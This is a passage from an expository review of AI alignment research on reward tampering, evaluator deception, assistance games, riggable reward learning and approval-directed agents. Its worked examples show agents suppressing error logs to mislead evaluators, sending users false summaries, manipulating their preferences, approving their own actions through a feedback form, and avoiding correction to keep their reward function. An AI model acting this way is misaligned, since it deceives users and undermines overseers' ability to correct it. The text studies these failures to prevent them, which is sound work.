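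So telling evaluators to be more suspicious is not a general solution, and it can do harm in the CUDA example. Suppose installations succeed only one time in ten. The agent should then install the driver and stop, for a return of 1. But an evaluator who is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure values stopping there at -4.4. Training then selects an attempted installation with normal logging, because its failures are at least visible, even though its true expected return is -2.5.

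Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The learned behavior switched exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and in all but four settings of the NumPy example. These results confirm the algebra more than they show how people judge, because real evaluators don't compute expected returns over every possible history of a computer. Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators do, but they consider this assumption optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also cite experiments in which trained language models misled human evaluators.

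They also leave out the important case where the agent describes its own results, because observations in their model depend only on the state of the world. They mention an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that the assets are growing. Alice is in the same position as that owner, because her assistant writes her weekly summary.

### Judging the whole history

One remedy in Everitt and colleagues' paper is to base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations instead of its latest observation. In the grid, such a function could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, pushes the diamond to the right and stops. The agent would lose the reward if it detoured to the tile with the fakes, however many diamonds appeared in the picture.

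More generally, if some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. Everitt and colleagues concede that this has little practical use, since a designer who could write down the policy wouldn't need a reward function to find it. A useful reward function has to reward success achieved in ways nobody planned, which again requires inferring from observations what really happened. In an unknown or random environment, a reliable policy usually doesn't even exist unless observations carry some information about the task.

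The equivalent for a human judge is to show her the commands as well as the log. In the CUDA example, this would expose the trick if she read as far as the added instruction and knew what it does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* includes a hypothetical case in which the same trick is buried in logs of thousands of lines. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on that paper's theory and starts from the premise that people may lack the time and capacity to assess a full run. An evaluator who doesn't have time to read the record has to guess, much as she would if it were missing.

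### Rewarding what the agent believes

The second proposal bases rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, introduces it with his dogs. He can't see them but is confident that they are in the kitchen, and he assumes they are resting because he can't hear them. He cares about their happiness and judges it by his mental model rather than by what he currently sees, so watching a film on television doesn't change his view of how they are doing.

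An agent built this way learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations and computes its reward from that model. In the grid, the model includes the agent's step onto the tile that produces fakes, so it still places the real diamond outside the goal area, and the agent gets no reward for the pictures on the lens.

Hibbard supports the idea with two worked examples but acknowledges that they don't prove it for a broad class of agents. The designer also has to specify what matters before the agent has learned its model, in terms that should later match something in that model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The model has to be accurate too. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it, but treats this as a simpler failure than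 wireheading that any agent with a bad model would face.

Everitt and colleagues make the conditions more precise. A belief can't contain information that the agent's history lacks, so some observations must reveal progress on the task. The grid meets this condition because the view starts out clean and the agent can clean it again. The reward function must also match how the model encodes beliefs. A model might encode 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterward. The old reward function would then encourage the opposite behavior. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent its retraining. This incentive disappears if the agent plans as if its present model would remain in use, provided that its reward function is fixed and its model affects the world only through its actions.

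That last condition is awkward when the judge is a person. If Alice could inspect what her assistant believes about her meals, it would gain nothing from a false summary, but its beliefs would also affect the world directly through her reactions. She would first need a way to read those beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators query the agent about the facts that matter to them, and note that this requires translating a machine's concepts into human ones. This is close to the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting a model to report what it knows about the world, which they describe as unsolved.

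### Telling the evaluator more, or correcting for what she misses

The most direct remedy is to let the evaluator see more. If she inspects the computer itself, $G_{obs}$ equals $G$ and the incentive to mislead her disappears. Full inspection takes a lot of resources, so Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few thorough evaluations with many less thorough ones. In principle, an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's exact policy and how the environment works could also give correct feedback without watching anything, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

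Alternatively, developers can leave the evaluator as she is and correct for what she can't see. If they know how she turns observations into beliefs, they can look for a return function that explains her choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, her choices determine the true return function only up to a constant and an *ambiguity*:

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

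$\operatorname{im} \Gamma$ is the set of return functions that some reward function could produce, and $\ker \mathbf{B}$ is the set of changes to the return function that average to zero under her beliefs, whatever she observes. A change that belongs to both sets would never affect her choices.

The correction works in the NumPy example, where the ambiguity is zero, but the CUDA example does have ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether the agent chose to suppress errors or log them normally, so the overseer's feedback reveals only the average value of those two outcomes. If she considers them equally likely, a learner could infer a return function that overrates success with errors suppressed by 100 points, underrates success with normal logging by 100, and still predicts every choice she makes. An agent trained on that return function would suppress errors.

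In four test cases where ordinary RLHF chose a wrong policy, modeling the evaluator's beliefs led to the right one three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck because, according to the theory, the ambiguity remained. They also prove that where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values. But someone still has to find out what she believes, which varies between evaluators. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) simplifies this task by describing a belief as a list of how strongly various features seem to be present, instead of probabilities over entire histories, though some ambiguity can remain.

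### Why a changed preference is different

All of these remedies assume there is a correct verdict to recover. Lang and colleagues give their evaluator one reward function that never changes, so $G$ is well defined even when nobody can observe it. If she overrated the CUDA agent, she could check whether CUDA runs and withdraw her approval without changing her standard.

Overjustification is slightly different because she has no false belief about the verbose installation. Instead, she doesn't know that the option the agent passed up, an installation with a silent log, would have been equally good.

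Bob's two selves have different reward functions, so there is no single $G$ by which to judge either self's rating an error.

The two problems therefore need separate remedies. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) relies on model-based rewards to stop agents from deluding themselves. For agents that corrupt the people their rewards come from, it also proposes evaluating outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at a different time. A belief-based reward alone doesn't protect someone like Alice. If her assistant's reward depends on her satisfaction, and the assistant correctly believes that she has come to love burgers, it gets the full reward without any delusion.

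Judgment tampering is easier to define than preference tampering, but it can still be hard to undo. The correcting fact may be too technical for the overseer, or the agent may have deleted the only record of it. She may also refuse to believe it, particularly if the agent has spent months persuading her to distrust every other source. (Even an assistant that shares her goals can have reasons to interfere with what she sees.)

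### When beliefs and preferences change together

Flattery usually changes both what people believe and what they want. Suppose Alice writes a poor meal plan and her assistant calls it excellent. She now has a false belief that a dietitian could correct. If she also learns that the assistant praises every plan, she will probably stop trusting its praise. But after months of compliments, she may have come to want them. The dietitian can't show that this new preference is an error, and Alice may keep giving the assistant five stars for complimenting her.

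A false belief can also produce a lasting preference. If the assistant wrongly tells Alice that her blood pressure is fine, she has less reason to avoid salt. An accurate reading the next day would probably lead her to avoid salt again. If the reading came a year later, she might accept it, regret the lie and still prefer salty burgers. The deception would then count as judgment tampering early on and as a mixture of judgment and preference tampering later.

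A mood can affect a person's judgment without clearly misleading her or changing her values. An angry social media user who likes an angry post may fully understand it and have the same values as last week. She could change her mind after a night's sleep, even if new information might not change it. Lang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the evaluator is "stateless", and contrast this with work in which the evaluator's choices depend on a hidden state that changes over time, much like an emotion.

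Showing someone the facts can therefore only partly separate the two kinds of influence. If Alice sees an accurate record of her meals and drops her rating from five stars to three, the false summary accounts for two of the stars. We can't tell from the record whether she would have given the other three before she met the assistant.

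## Assistance games and where their protection fails

Bob's recommender gains by changing Bob, and the CUDA agent gains by misleading its evaluator. An assistance game is supposed to remove both incentives, because the agent treats what the person says and does only as evidence of what she values.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the shared reward as $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the robot, and $\theta$ describes what the human values. Before the game begins, $\theta$ is drawn at random, and the robot knows only the distribution it was drawn from. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did, but the robot never sees the reward.

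In their worked example, the two players make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. A robot that starts with no information about $\theta$ and sees two staples concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 1/3. It uses the average of that range, 1/6, and makes 90 staples, for an expected reward of 75.

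The human also has a reason to teach. If $\theta$ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each item is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, she therefore makes one of each and gives up the 0.02. Her teaching and the robot's learning both follow from the shared reward, without anyone programming them in.

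### Why manipulation should gain nothing

Suppose the robot could jam the staple machine before the human's turn, so that she could make only paperclips. It would then see her make two paperclips, but its estimate of $\theta$ would stay at 1/2 because it would know she had no other option. The best it could do is make 50 of each, for an expected reward of 50. If it leaves the machine alone, two times in three it learns that she has a strong preference and its expected reward is 75; otherwise it is 50. The average is about 67, so tampering with her behavior lowers the robot's expected reward by about 17.

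The general reason is a property of Bayesian learning. Let $d$ be the data the agent might receive from the person and $\pi$ the policy it follows. As long as $\theta$ is a fixed fact that the policy cannot affect,

$$\sum_d P(d \mid \pi)\, P(\theta \mid d, \pi) = P(\theta)$$

Whatever the agent does, the average of the beliefs it could hold after hearing an answer, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is, equals its current belief. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) illustrates this with a robot that finds paperclips easier to make than pencils. The robot asks its supervisor which she wants, but words the question so that she will almost certainly answer "paperclips". If the robot understands how loaded the question is, her answer gives it almost no information about what she wants.

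Everitt and colleagues call this design *direct learning* and state what it guarantees. They use three assumptions about the data the user provides:

- The data are private to the agent, so they affect the world only through what the agent does with them.
- The data reveal what the user wants and nothing about how the world works.
- The reward does not depend on the data themselves.

The first and third assumptions together imply that every causal path from the data to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, so the data can help the agent only by informing it. The second assumption implies that the data can inform it only about the reward function the user intends. The agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is therefore to make them more informative about that function.

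Everyday conversation easily breaks these assumptions. If Alice's complaints also reveal when she will be home, her assistant has a reason to provoke complaints. If she enjoys being consulted, the reward depends on whether the assistant consults her. Everitt and colleagues expect such assumptions to hold only partly in many settings, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters.

Even when they hold, the remaining incentive can still cause harm. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, it leads the agent to go straight to the user to find out which objects to collect, as the designers would want. But Everitt and colleagues point out that it might also lead an agent to forcefully interrogate the user. The shared reward gives some protection because Alice's distress counts against the agent's score. However, the agent has to know how much she minds, and the value of the answers over the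 years may outweigh her distress. An evening of questioning that lowers the score by 100 points is worthwhile if it improves each of the next 1,000 meals by more than a tenth of a point. Threats might produce unreliable answers, which a careful learner would discount, but reading her diary would avoid that problem.

A forced verdict, at least, is useless to this agent. If Alice gives five stars only to protect her prescription refills, an assistant that knows this learns nothing from the rating about whether she liked her meals.

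### When the agent misreads behavior

To learn from Alice, the agent needs a *likelihood function*, which gives the probability of each action she might take, given what she values. Everitt and colleagues argue that the agent can't learn this function from data within the model, because it never observes $\theta$ or the resulting rewards and so has nothing to check the function against. The designer therefore has to supply it.

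A common model of human behavior is *Boltzmann rationality*, which assumes that people usually pick the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is the action's value and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a faster way to solve assistance games that also lets designers drop the assumption of a rational human, though they still have to specify how the actual human behaves.

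*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows what can happen when the agent gets this wrong. Some AI safety researchers had argued that an agent in an assistance game could not wirehead, because it uses its observations only as evidence. Others replied that the agent still depends on a signal that can go wrong. The paper's example has two states, which can be pictured as rooms. The robot can move itself and the human to either room with certainty, or let the human act. Nothing she does in Room 1 affects where they go next, so her behavior there gives no evidence of which room she prefers.

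She actually prefers Room 1. In Room 2 she signals that she wants to leave, which works half the time, but a sensor fault makes the robot record every such signal as a request to stay. The robot has two explanations:

| Explanation | What she wants | Sensor in Room 2 | What the robot should see in Room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Room 1 | faulty | always "stay", and they leave half the time |
| H2 | Room 2 | working | always "stay", and they leave half the time |

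According to H2, she is trying to stay and succeeds only half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations, so the robot can't tell which is true, however long it watches her. If it starts 90 percent confident in H2 because faults are rare, it will still be 90 percent confident after a million steps. Its best policy is then to keep her in Room 2 permanently, which is the worst outcome for her.

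This robot settled in a place where the evidence happened to look good, without causing the fault or seeking it out. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* concludes that highly intelligent agents of this kind may be prone to wireheading, but adds that they may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learning agents, because its example needs a much more elaborate setup than the equivalent one for ordinary reinforcement learning. Everitt and Hutter distinguish a *direct* incentive to corrupt data, where the agent wants the false data, from an *indirect* one, where it prefers the corrupting policy for some other reason. The indirect kind is dangerous mainly if the false data then encourage the agent to continue, as they do in Room 2.

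Cross-checking can help. If at most $q$ situations give false readings, the agent can learn the true value of a situation from one source known to be reliable, or from more than $2q$ sources, since a majority must then be right. With one faulty room, three sources are enough. The two-room robot can learn about Room 2 only from Room 2 itself. If the human could tell it in Room 1 what she thinks of Room 2, the problem would disappear.

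But the majority vote assumes that errors are tied to particular places. That is plausible for a faulty sensor, but much less so for a mistaken belief. If Alice wrongly thinks her blood pressure is fine, asking her in ten places will give the same wrong answer ten times.

### When the agent can change what the person wants

The argument so far depends on $\theta$ being fixed. Everitt and colleagues say that direct-learning agents cannot tamper with their reward function "by definition", but this holds only because their causal diagrams have no arrow from the agent's actions to the user's preferences. Adding one creates a path from action to preference to reward, so changing the user's preferences can become an instrumental goal again.

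The office-supplies game shows how much a robot could gain by changing the human's preferences. If she likes paperclips and staples equally, the robot can earn at most 50 points. If she cares only about staples, it can earn 90. A robot that could shift her from the first preference to the second, and whose reward followed her new tastes, would gain 40 points without becoming any better at making either item. Moderate tastes are harder to satisfy than extreme ones in this game, and Russell suspected the same of people's taste in political posts.

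A designer might still keep $\theta$ fixed in the agent's model. The agent then has no incentive to try to change Alice's values, because its model assumes they can't change. For the same reason, it can't detect a change it has caused. After a year of soothing Alice and giving her burgers, it would treat her requests as evidence about a constant $\theta$ and conclude that she had cared about burgers all along. Defining $\theta$ as what she valued on the first day would avoid this mistake, but the agent would then ignore every later change in her values, including those she reached on her own.

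### When the agent corrupts its own feedback

Everitt and Hutter describe AIgov, an imaginary system that runs a city's water, traffic and budget and learns what residents want from a web form. It discovers that it can submit the form itself, and soon it uses the form to approve everything it does, including these submissions.

An ideal Bayesian learner would give those clicks no weight, because it would account for where they came from. AIgov fails because its planner uses information that its *reward predictor*, the separate part that converts feedback into reward, does not. Engineers like this separation because they can attach a reward predictor to almost any reinforcement-learning algorithm. But if the planner can identify a click as fake or a question as loaded, and the predictor treats the resulting feedback as genuine, the planner can gain reward by supplying misleading feedback.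 Even a likelihood model built in good faith is at risk because, as Everitt and colleagues note, a model of people sensibly pursuing their goals doesn't describe data that the agent has tampered with.

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) identifies which ways of learning a reward function are open to such manipulation. It describes a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ that the process assigns to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. The agent tries to maximize the reward function it ends up with.

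A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function is a fact about the world that the agent is in, and the history only helps it find out which world that is:

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here $\mu$ runs over the possible environments, and $\eta$ specifies which reward functions are right in each. A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, what it will learn. More precisely, the expected value of $\sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$ must be the same for every policy, from any point onward. Otherwise, the process is *riggable*.

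Their running example is a child who decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. Being a banker gives a reward of 10, and being a doctor gives a reward of 1. The type of learning process depends on what the child expects to hear.

| What the child expects | Type of process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | unriggable but influenceable |
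| The mother will say banker and the father will say doctor | riggable |

In the last case the child isn't learning anything, because choosing which parent to ask means choosing the career. Alice's assistant would be in the same position if it knew that she asks for salad in the morning and burgers late at night, and could choose when to ask her what she wants.

Now add a cost of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career is right.

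| Action | Reward if banker is right | Reward if doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher in both columns. The child still asks the mother, because it knows in advance that her answer will make the banker column count and earn it 9 points, while the father's answer would earn it only 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never does it. Conversely, every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice after some relabeling of its reward functions.

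An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the side whose win is rewarded, so reversing the reward doesn't rig the process. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and loses.

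Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, over a large enough set of possible environments, with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best behavior. This counterpart can be artificial. For the child whose parents answer independently, in one such counterpart the right reward when both parents would say banker is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which nobody intended. Making the target a fact about the world stops the agent from changing it, but the designer can still have chosen a bad target.

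One could also keep the learning process unchanged and forbid policies that exploit it. Everitt and Hutter discuss a test that allows a policy only if the agent expects the reward predictor's beliefs to be the same afterwards, on average, as they are now. This rules out fake clicks and loaded questions, but it can also rule out honest questions. If the agent already knows Alice's truthful answer, it can predict how that answer will shift the predictor's beliefs, and the test may then reject every available policy.

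### What the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to explain another remedy. If an agent is told to maximize the reward function that someone wrote and put in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence that function. If someone will write the function an hour from now, the agent can write its own instead. But if the agent is told to maximize whatever someone *would have* written had nobody switched it on, it again can't influence the function. It can still put a note in the envelope, but it can't learn from that note what would otherwise have been there.

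More generally, the designer picks a safe policy $\pi_{safe}$, and the agent optimizes the reward function that people's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. Alice's assistant might estimate what she would want today if it had spent the past six months taking orders and saying nothing about her health, and soothing her doesn't change what she would want in that case.

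Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The father was one step away and the mother two, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The safe policy was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. They trained an ordinary agent and a counterfactual one 1,000 times in each setting.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
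|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | -0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but has to hear her answer before the banker reward counts in full. In the second, it knows that either parent would say doctor, and it avoids asking because the banker reward counts for half until it asks. The experiment illustrates the theory more than it tests the remedy, because the environment has only twelve squares and the agents know how the parents might answer.

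One advantage of the counterfactual design over direct learning is that nobody has to specify how Alice's behavior reveals her values. According to Everitt and colleagues, the agent can estimate what she would have said, provided that the causes of her feedback can be learned and work the same way in the real and imagined histories.

The approach also has drawbacks. The agent has to simulate a second history alongside the real one, in principle at every step. Everitt and Hutter point out that it also can't ask about something it needs to know, and learns it only if the safe policy would have happened to bring it up. And it may ignore a real correction that the person would not have made under the safe policy. This last drawback is serious because many corrections are complaints about what the agent did. If the assistant orders a dish that Alice turns out to hate, her complaint may be ignored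 because in the simulated history, where the assistant stays silent for six months, she never tastes the dish and doesn't complain about it.

The outcome also depends heavily on the choice of safe policy, which in the grid made the mother the authority on the child's career. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that designers of uninfluenceable learning must define a lot rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The designs that best resist manipulation are also the hardest to repair because, they say, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

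### Hiding information from someone whose goals it shares

Even if the designers get all of this right and the agent wants exactly what the human wants, it may still have reasons to control what she sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistance games in which neither player sees everything. They define an action as interfering with the human's observations if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but given her strictly more information.

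In the first example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and -2 if it doesn't. Without a log, she should skip the experiment and get 0, because running it is worth -0.5 on average. With a log, she runs it only when CUDA works, for an average of 0.5. The best assistant turns logging on and reveals its own failures, unlike the agent trained by RLHF that hid them. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with the human's observations when both players act optimally.

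An assistant that knows something the human doesn't may have to interfere with what she observes. In one example, she has asked for a list of available CUDA versions. The assistant can see which ones are compatible with her other software, but it can't tell her and can only remove entries from the list. In every optimal solution, it hides the incompatible versions so that she picks one that works. If she knows that this is its policy, she learns more from the shorter list than she would from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when interference is judged by the agent's whole policy in this way, there is always an optimal solution without it. If she doesn't know the policy, she may wrongly believe that the missing versions are unavailable. Even then, hiding them isn't judgment tampering, because it improves her result and not merely her opinion of the assistant.

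Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason to interfere disappears if the assistant can send her unlimited messages. They doubt that this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read, and people and machines will sometimes misunderstand each other.

An assistant may also interfere with what a human sees in order to learn what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the processor's brand. Both machines use ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant will later have to choose between the two types of machine for her, so it makes one of these look like a graphics machine and watches which she picks. The incentive to get more informative data, which could also lead to interrogation,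 here leads the assistant to deceive her.

She could avoid this by picking the first machine as a code for "I prefer graphics chips", but few people would think of that. She also wouldn't need the code if she and the AI could communicate in both directions. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking her about every decision would be tiresome if there were many.

Finally, the assistant may hide information because the human makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that identifies the better setting but not the values. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4. Under Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, she then chooses correctly 98 percent of the time, for an average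 reward of about 3.93. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9 percent of the time when the better setting is worth 7 but only 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1, and her average reward falls to about 3.86.

The summary helps because it makes a small difference look bigger than it is, which stops her from choosing carelessly. Emmons and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that the manual is long and easy to misread, but length plays no part in the calculation. Justifying the summary by its exaggeration is less comfortable, since the same method would let an assistant exaggerate whatever it thinks she should take more seriously.

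They also simulated a shopper choosing among five products. She knows one attribute of each, and the assistant knows a second attribute of some of them and can hide products from her. When she chooses almost at random, the assistant does best by hiding four of the five, which amounts to choosing for her, even if it knows less about the products than she does. As she becomes more rational, hiding too many products wastes what she knows. For a fairly rational shopper, an assistant with no private information should hide nothing, and one that knows more should hide more. The shopper follows a formula and no human subjects took part, so the simulation doesn't show how rational real people are.

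A person who sees a shortened list can't tell whether her assistant removed options that wouldn't work or options that would have made the assistant look bad. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. For the CUDA list, this would take one line of text. For the choice between two computers, disclosing the trick would amount to asking her an ordinary question, and the assistant was using the trick to spare her that question.

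## Approval-directed agents and where their protection fails

An agent in an assistance game is rewarded according to what Alice values for as long as the game lasts, so it has a stake in her future. The approval-directed agent that Christiano describes in his essay on Arbital has no such stake, because it picks each action by the rating its overseer would give on reflection and never adds up ratings over time.

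An agent that plans to maximize its overseer's approval sounds similar but behaves very differently. Let $A_\theta(s,a)$ be the rating that the overseer would give action $a$ in situation $s$ if her cognitive state were $\theta$. The planner chooses its policy to maximize the total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

while the approval-directed agent chooses only its next action:

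$$a_t = \arg\max_a\, \mathbb{E}\left[A_{\theta_t}(s_t,a)\right]$$

The planner can gain by changing the overseer because its action today affects every later $\theta$. The approval-directed agent chooses its action after $\theta_t$ is settled, so that action cannot change $\theta_t$.

Suppose Alice would rate encouragement to eat well at 0.7 every day. She would rate soothing at 0.2 today, but once soothed she would rate more soothing at 0.9. Over ten days, soothing would total 0.2 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.3 and encouragement would total 7, so the planner soothes her. The approval-directed agent compares only today's ratings, 0.2 and 0.7, and encourages her.

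A short horizon alone would not achieve this, as the clickbait recommender showed, but Alice's ratings are supposed to take later consequences into account. Because the agent's foresight comes from her, the quality of its decisions is limited by whichever of them is weaker. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that look good to Hugh, whether or not they are good. Christiano hopes to raise this limit by imagining a better-equipped Hugh, who has assistants and powerful computers and rates small steps such as which lines of play to explore.

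The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for waiting, Arthur waits.

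### Judging with the evaluator as it is now

The device that protects Alice here is easier to see when the evaluator is a program. Everitt and colleagues use another version of their grid, in which two adjustable numbers determine the reward:

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

The designers want a reward of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts by rewarding rocks instead. If the agent passes a tile that represents the user, the user corrects both rewards. Two other tiles each flip one reward between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on them. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent uses these tiles to set both rewards to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

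*Current-reward-function optimization* removes the agent's gain from changing its reward parameters. At step $k$, the agent evaluates every future state with the reward function it has at step $k$, so its objective changes from $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ to $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$. If diamonds currently reduce its reward, a plan that fills the goal area with diamonds scores badly, even if the parameters would have changed by then. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code.

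The AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, calls agents of this kind *observation-utility agents* and treats approval direction as a second use of the same device. He counts assistance games among the first kind. Their weakness, he argues, is that someone still has to define how much the human likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. Approval-directed agents put the person into the position that the reward function held. (Demski calls the two problems the "easy" and "hard" problems of wireheading.)

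Suppose the assistant considers brainwashing Alice so that next month she will approve of everything. If it scores plans by predicting her ratings next month, it will rate this plan highly. If it scores them by her present standards, it will give the plan the low rating she would give now to being brainwashed, even if it predicts that she would be delighted afterward.

### An agent that protects its evaluator

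Judging with the current evaluator creates a new difficulty, because the evaluator may change before the agent has finished. The grid agent could spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, be corrected when it passes the user, and spend the next several steps removing the rocks to make room for diamonds. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues show that it will walk around the user, leave the tiles alone and keep gathering rocks. Under three assumptions about the reward function, the only instrumental goal such an agent can have for that function is to preserve it.

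Suppose Alice's assistant scores the coming year by her present wishes, but knows that next year it will follow whatever wishes she has then. It has an incentive to stop her from changing her mind, for example by keeping her away from a friend or an article that might persuade her. It has no incentive to brainwash her, but shielding her from good reasons still counts as influence under the definition used for Bob.

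Everitt and colleagues propose instead an agent that ignores the coming change. It plans as though it would control all of its future actions and keep its present reward function. In the grid, it heads for the rocks without avoiding the user, receives the correction on the way, and then gathers diamonds as intended. It doesn't seek the correction either, so if the user stood off its route, it would keep gathering rocks.

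The three assumptions match those for direct learning, with the reward function in place of the user's data. If an agent ignores changes to its reward function, two of them are enough to ensure it has no instrumental goal to influence that function: the function is private, and the reward doesn't depend on what the function is at the time. An agent that foresees the changes also needs the third assumption, that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, it might modify the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

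Alice does her own shopping, so her standards affect what she buys. If her present standards favor vegetables, her assistant can get more vegetables into the house by making her fonder of them, even if it ignores how she will rate anything later. If she cares what kind of person she becomes, as Bob did before his conversion, her ratings also depend on what her standards will be. This is probably good for her, because it lets her object to being changed.

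The choice between the two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. Developers might make this choice without noticing when they pick a standard learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA naturally take changes to the reward function into account, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

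An agent that picks its next action only by that action's rating has no tendency of its own toward stability or instability. According to Christiano, it inherits one or the other from its overseer. If the overseer, Hugh, approves of actions that would change how his agent, Arthur, makes decisions, Arthur takes them. If Alice approves of being shielded from burger advertisements, her assistant will shield her, and she may later regret having asked.

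### When the model of the overseer is wrong

Alice can't judge every action an agent considers, so the agent has to learn a model of her. Demski names trust in this model as one of the two main problems with approval direction. He illustrates a related problem with a system that learns what bridge-building is from labeled examples. One hypothesis is that bridge-building means building bridges, and another is that it means whatever people labeled as bridge-building in these records. The second always fits the labels at least as well as the first, and more labels can't rule it out, because it matches any label people give.

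An approval-directed agent can deceive its overseer, Alice, if its model learns to predict the ratings she enters instead of what she would conclude after a few hours of thought. The two agree wherever she judged well, but where she misread something, predicting the ratings she enters fits the records better. A model that learned to do this would predict five stars for a convincing false summary of her meals. The agent would then send one, even though it is following the approval-directed procedure and has no plan to change her.

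Demski suggests asking people about invented cases where the two hypotheses give different answers, including imaginary worlds in which nobody is labeling anything. For an advanced system, developers would have to explain the system's concepts in terms people understand, which he regards as a large problem in itself.

To address actions that Hugh overrates by mistake, Christiano proposes that the agent's internal decisions, such as which calculation Arthur runs next, should also be ones that Hugh would approve. Hugh wouldn't approve a search for his own mistakes. It is unclear whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent agent this way, without goal-directed parts inside it, and Christiano considers this perhaps the most important open question.

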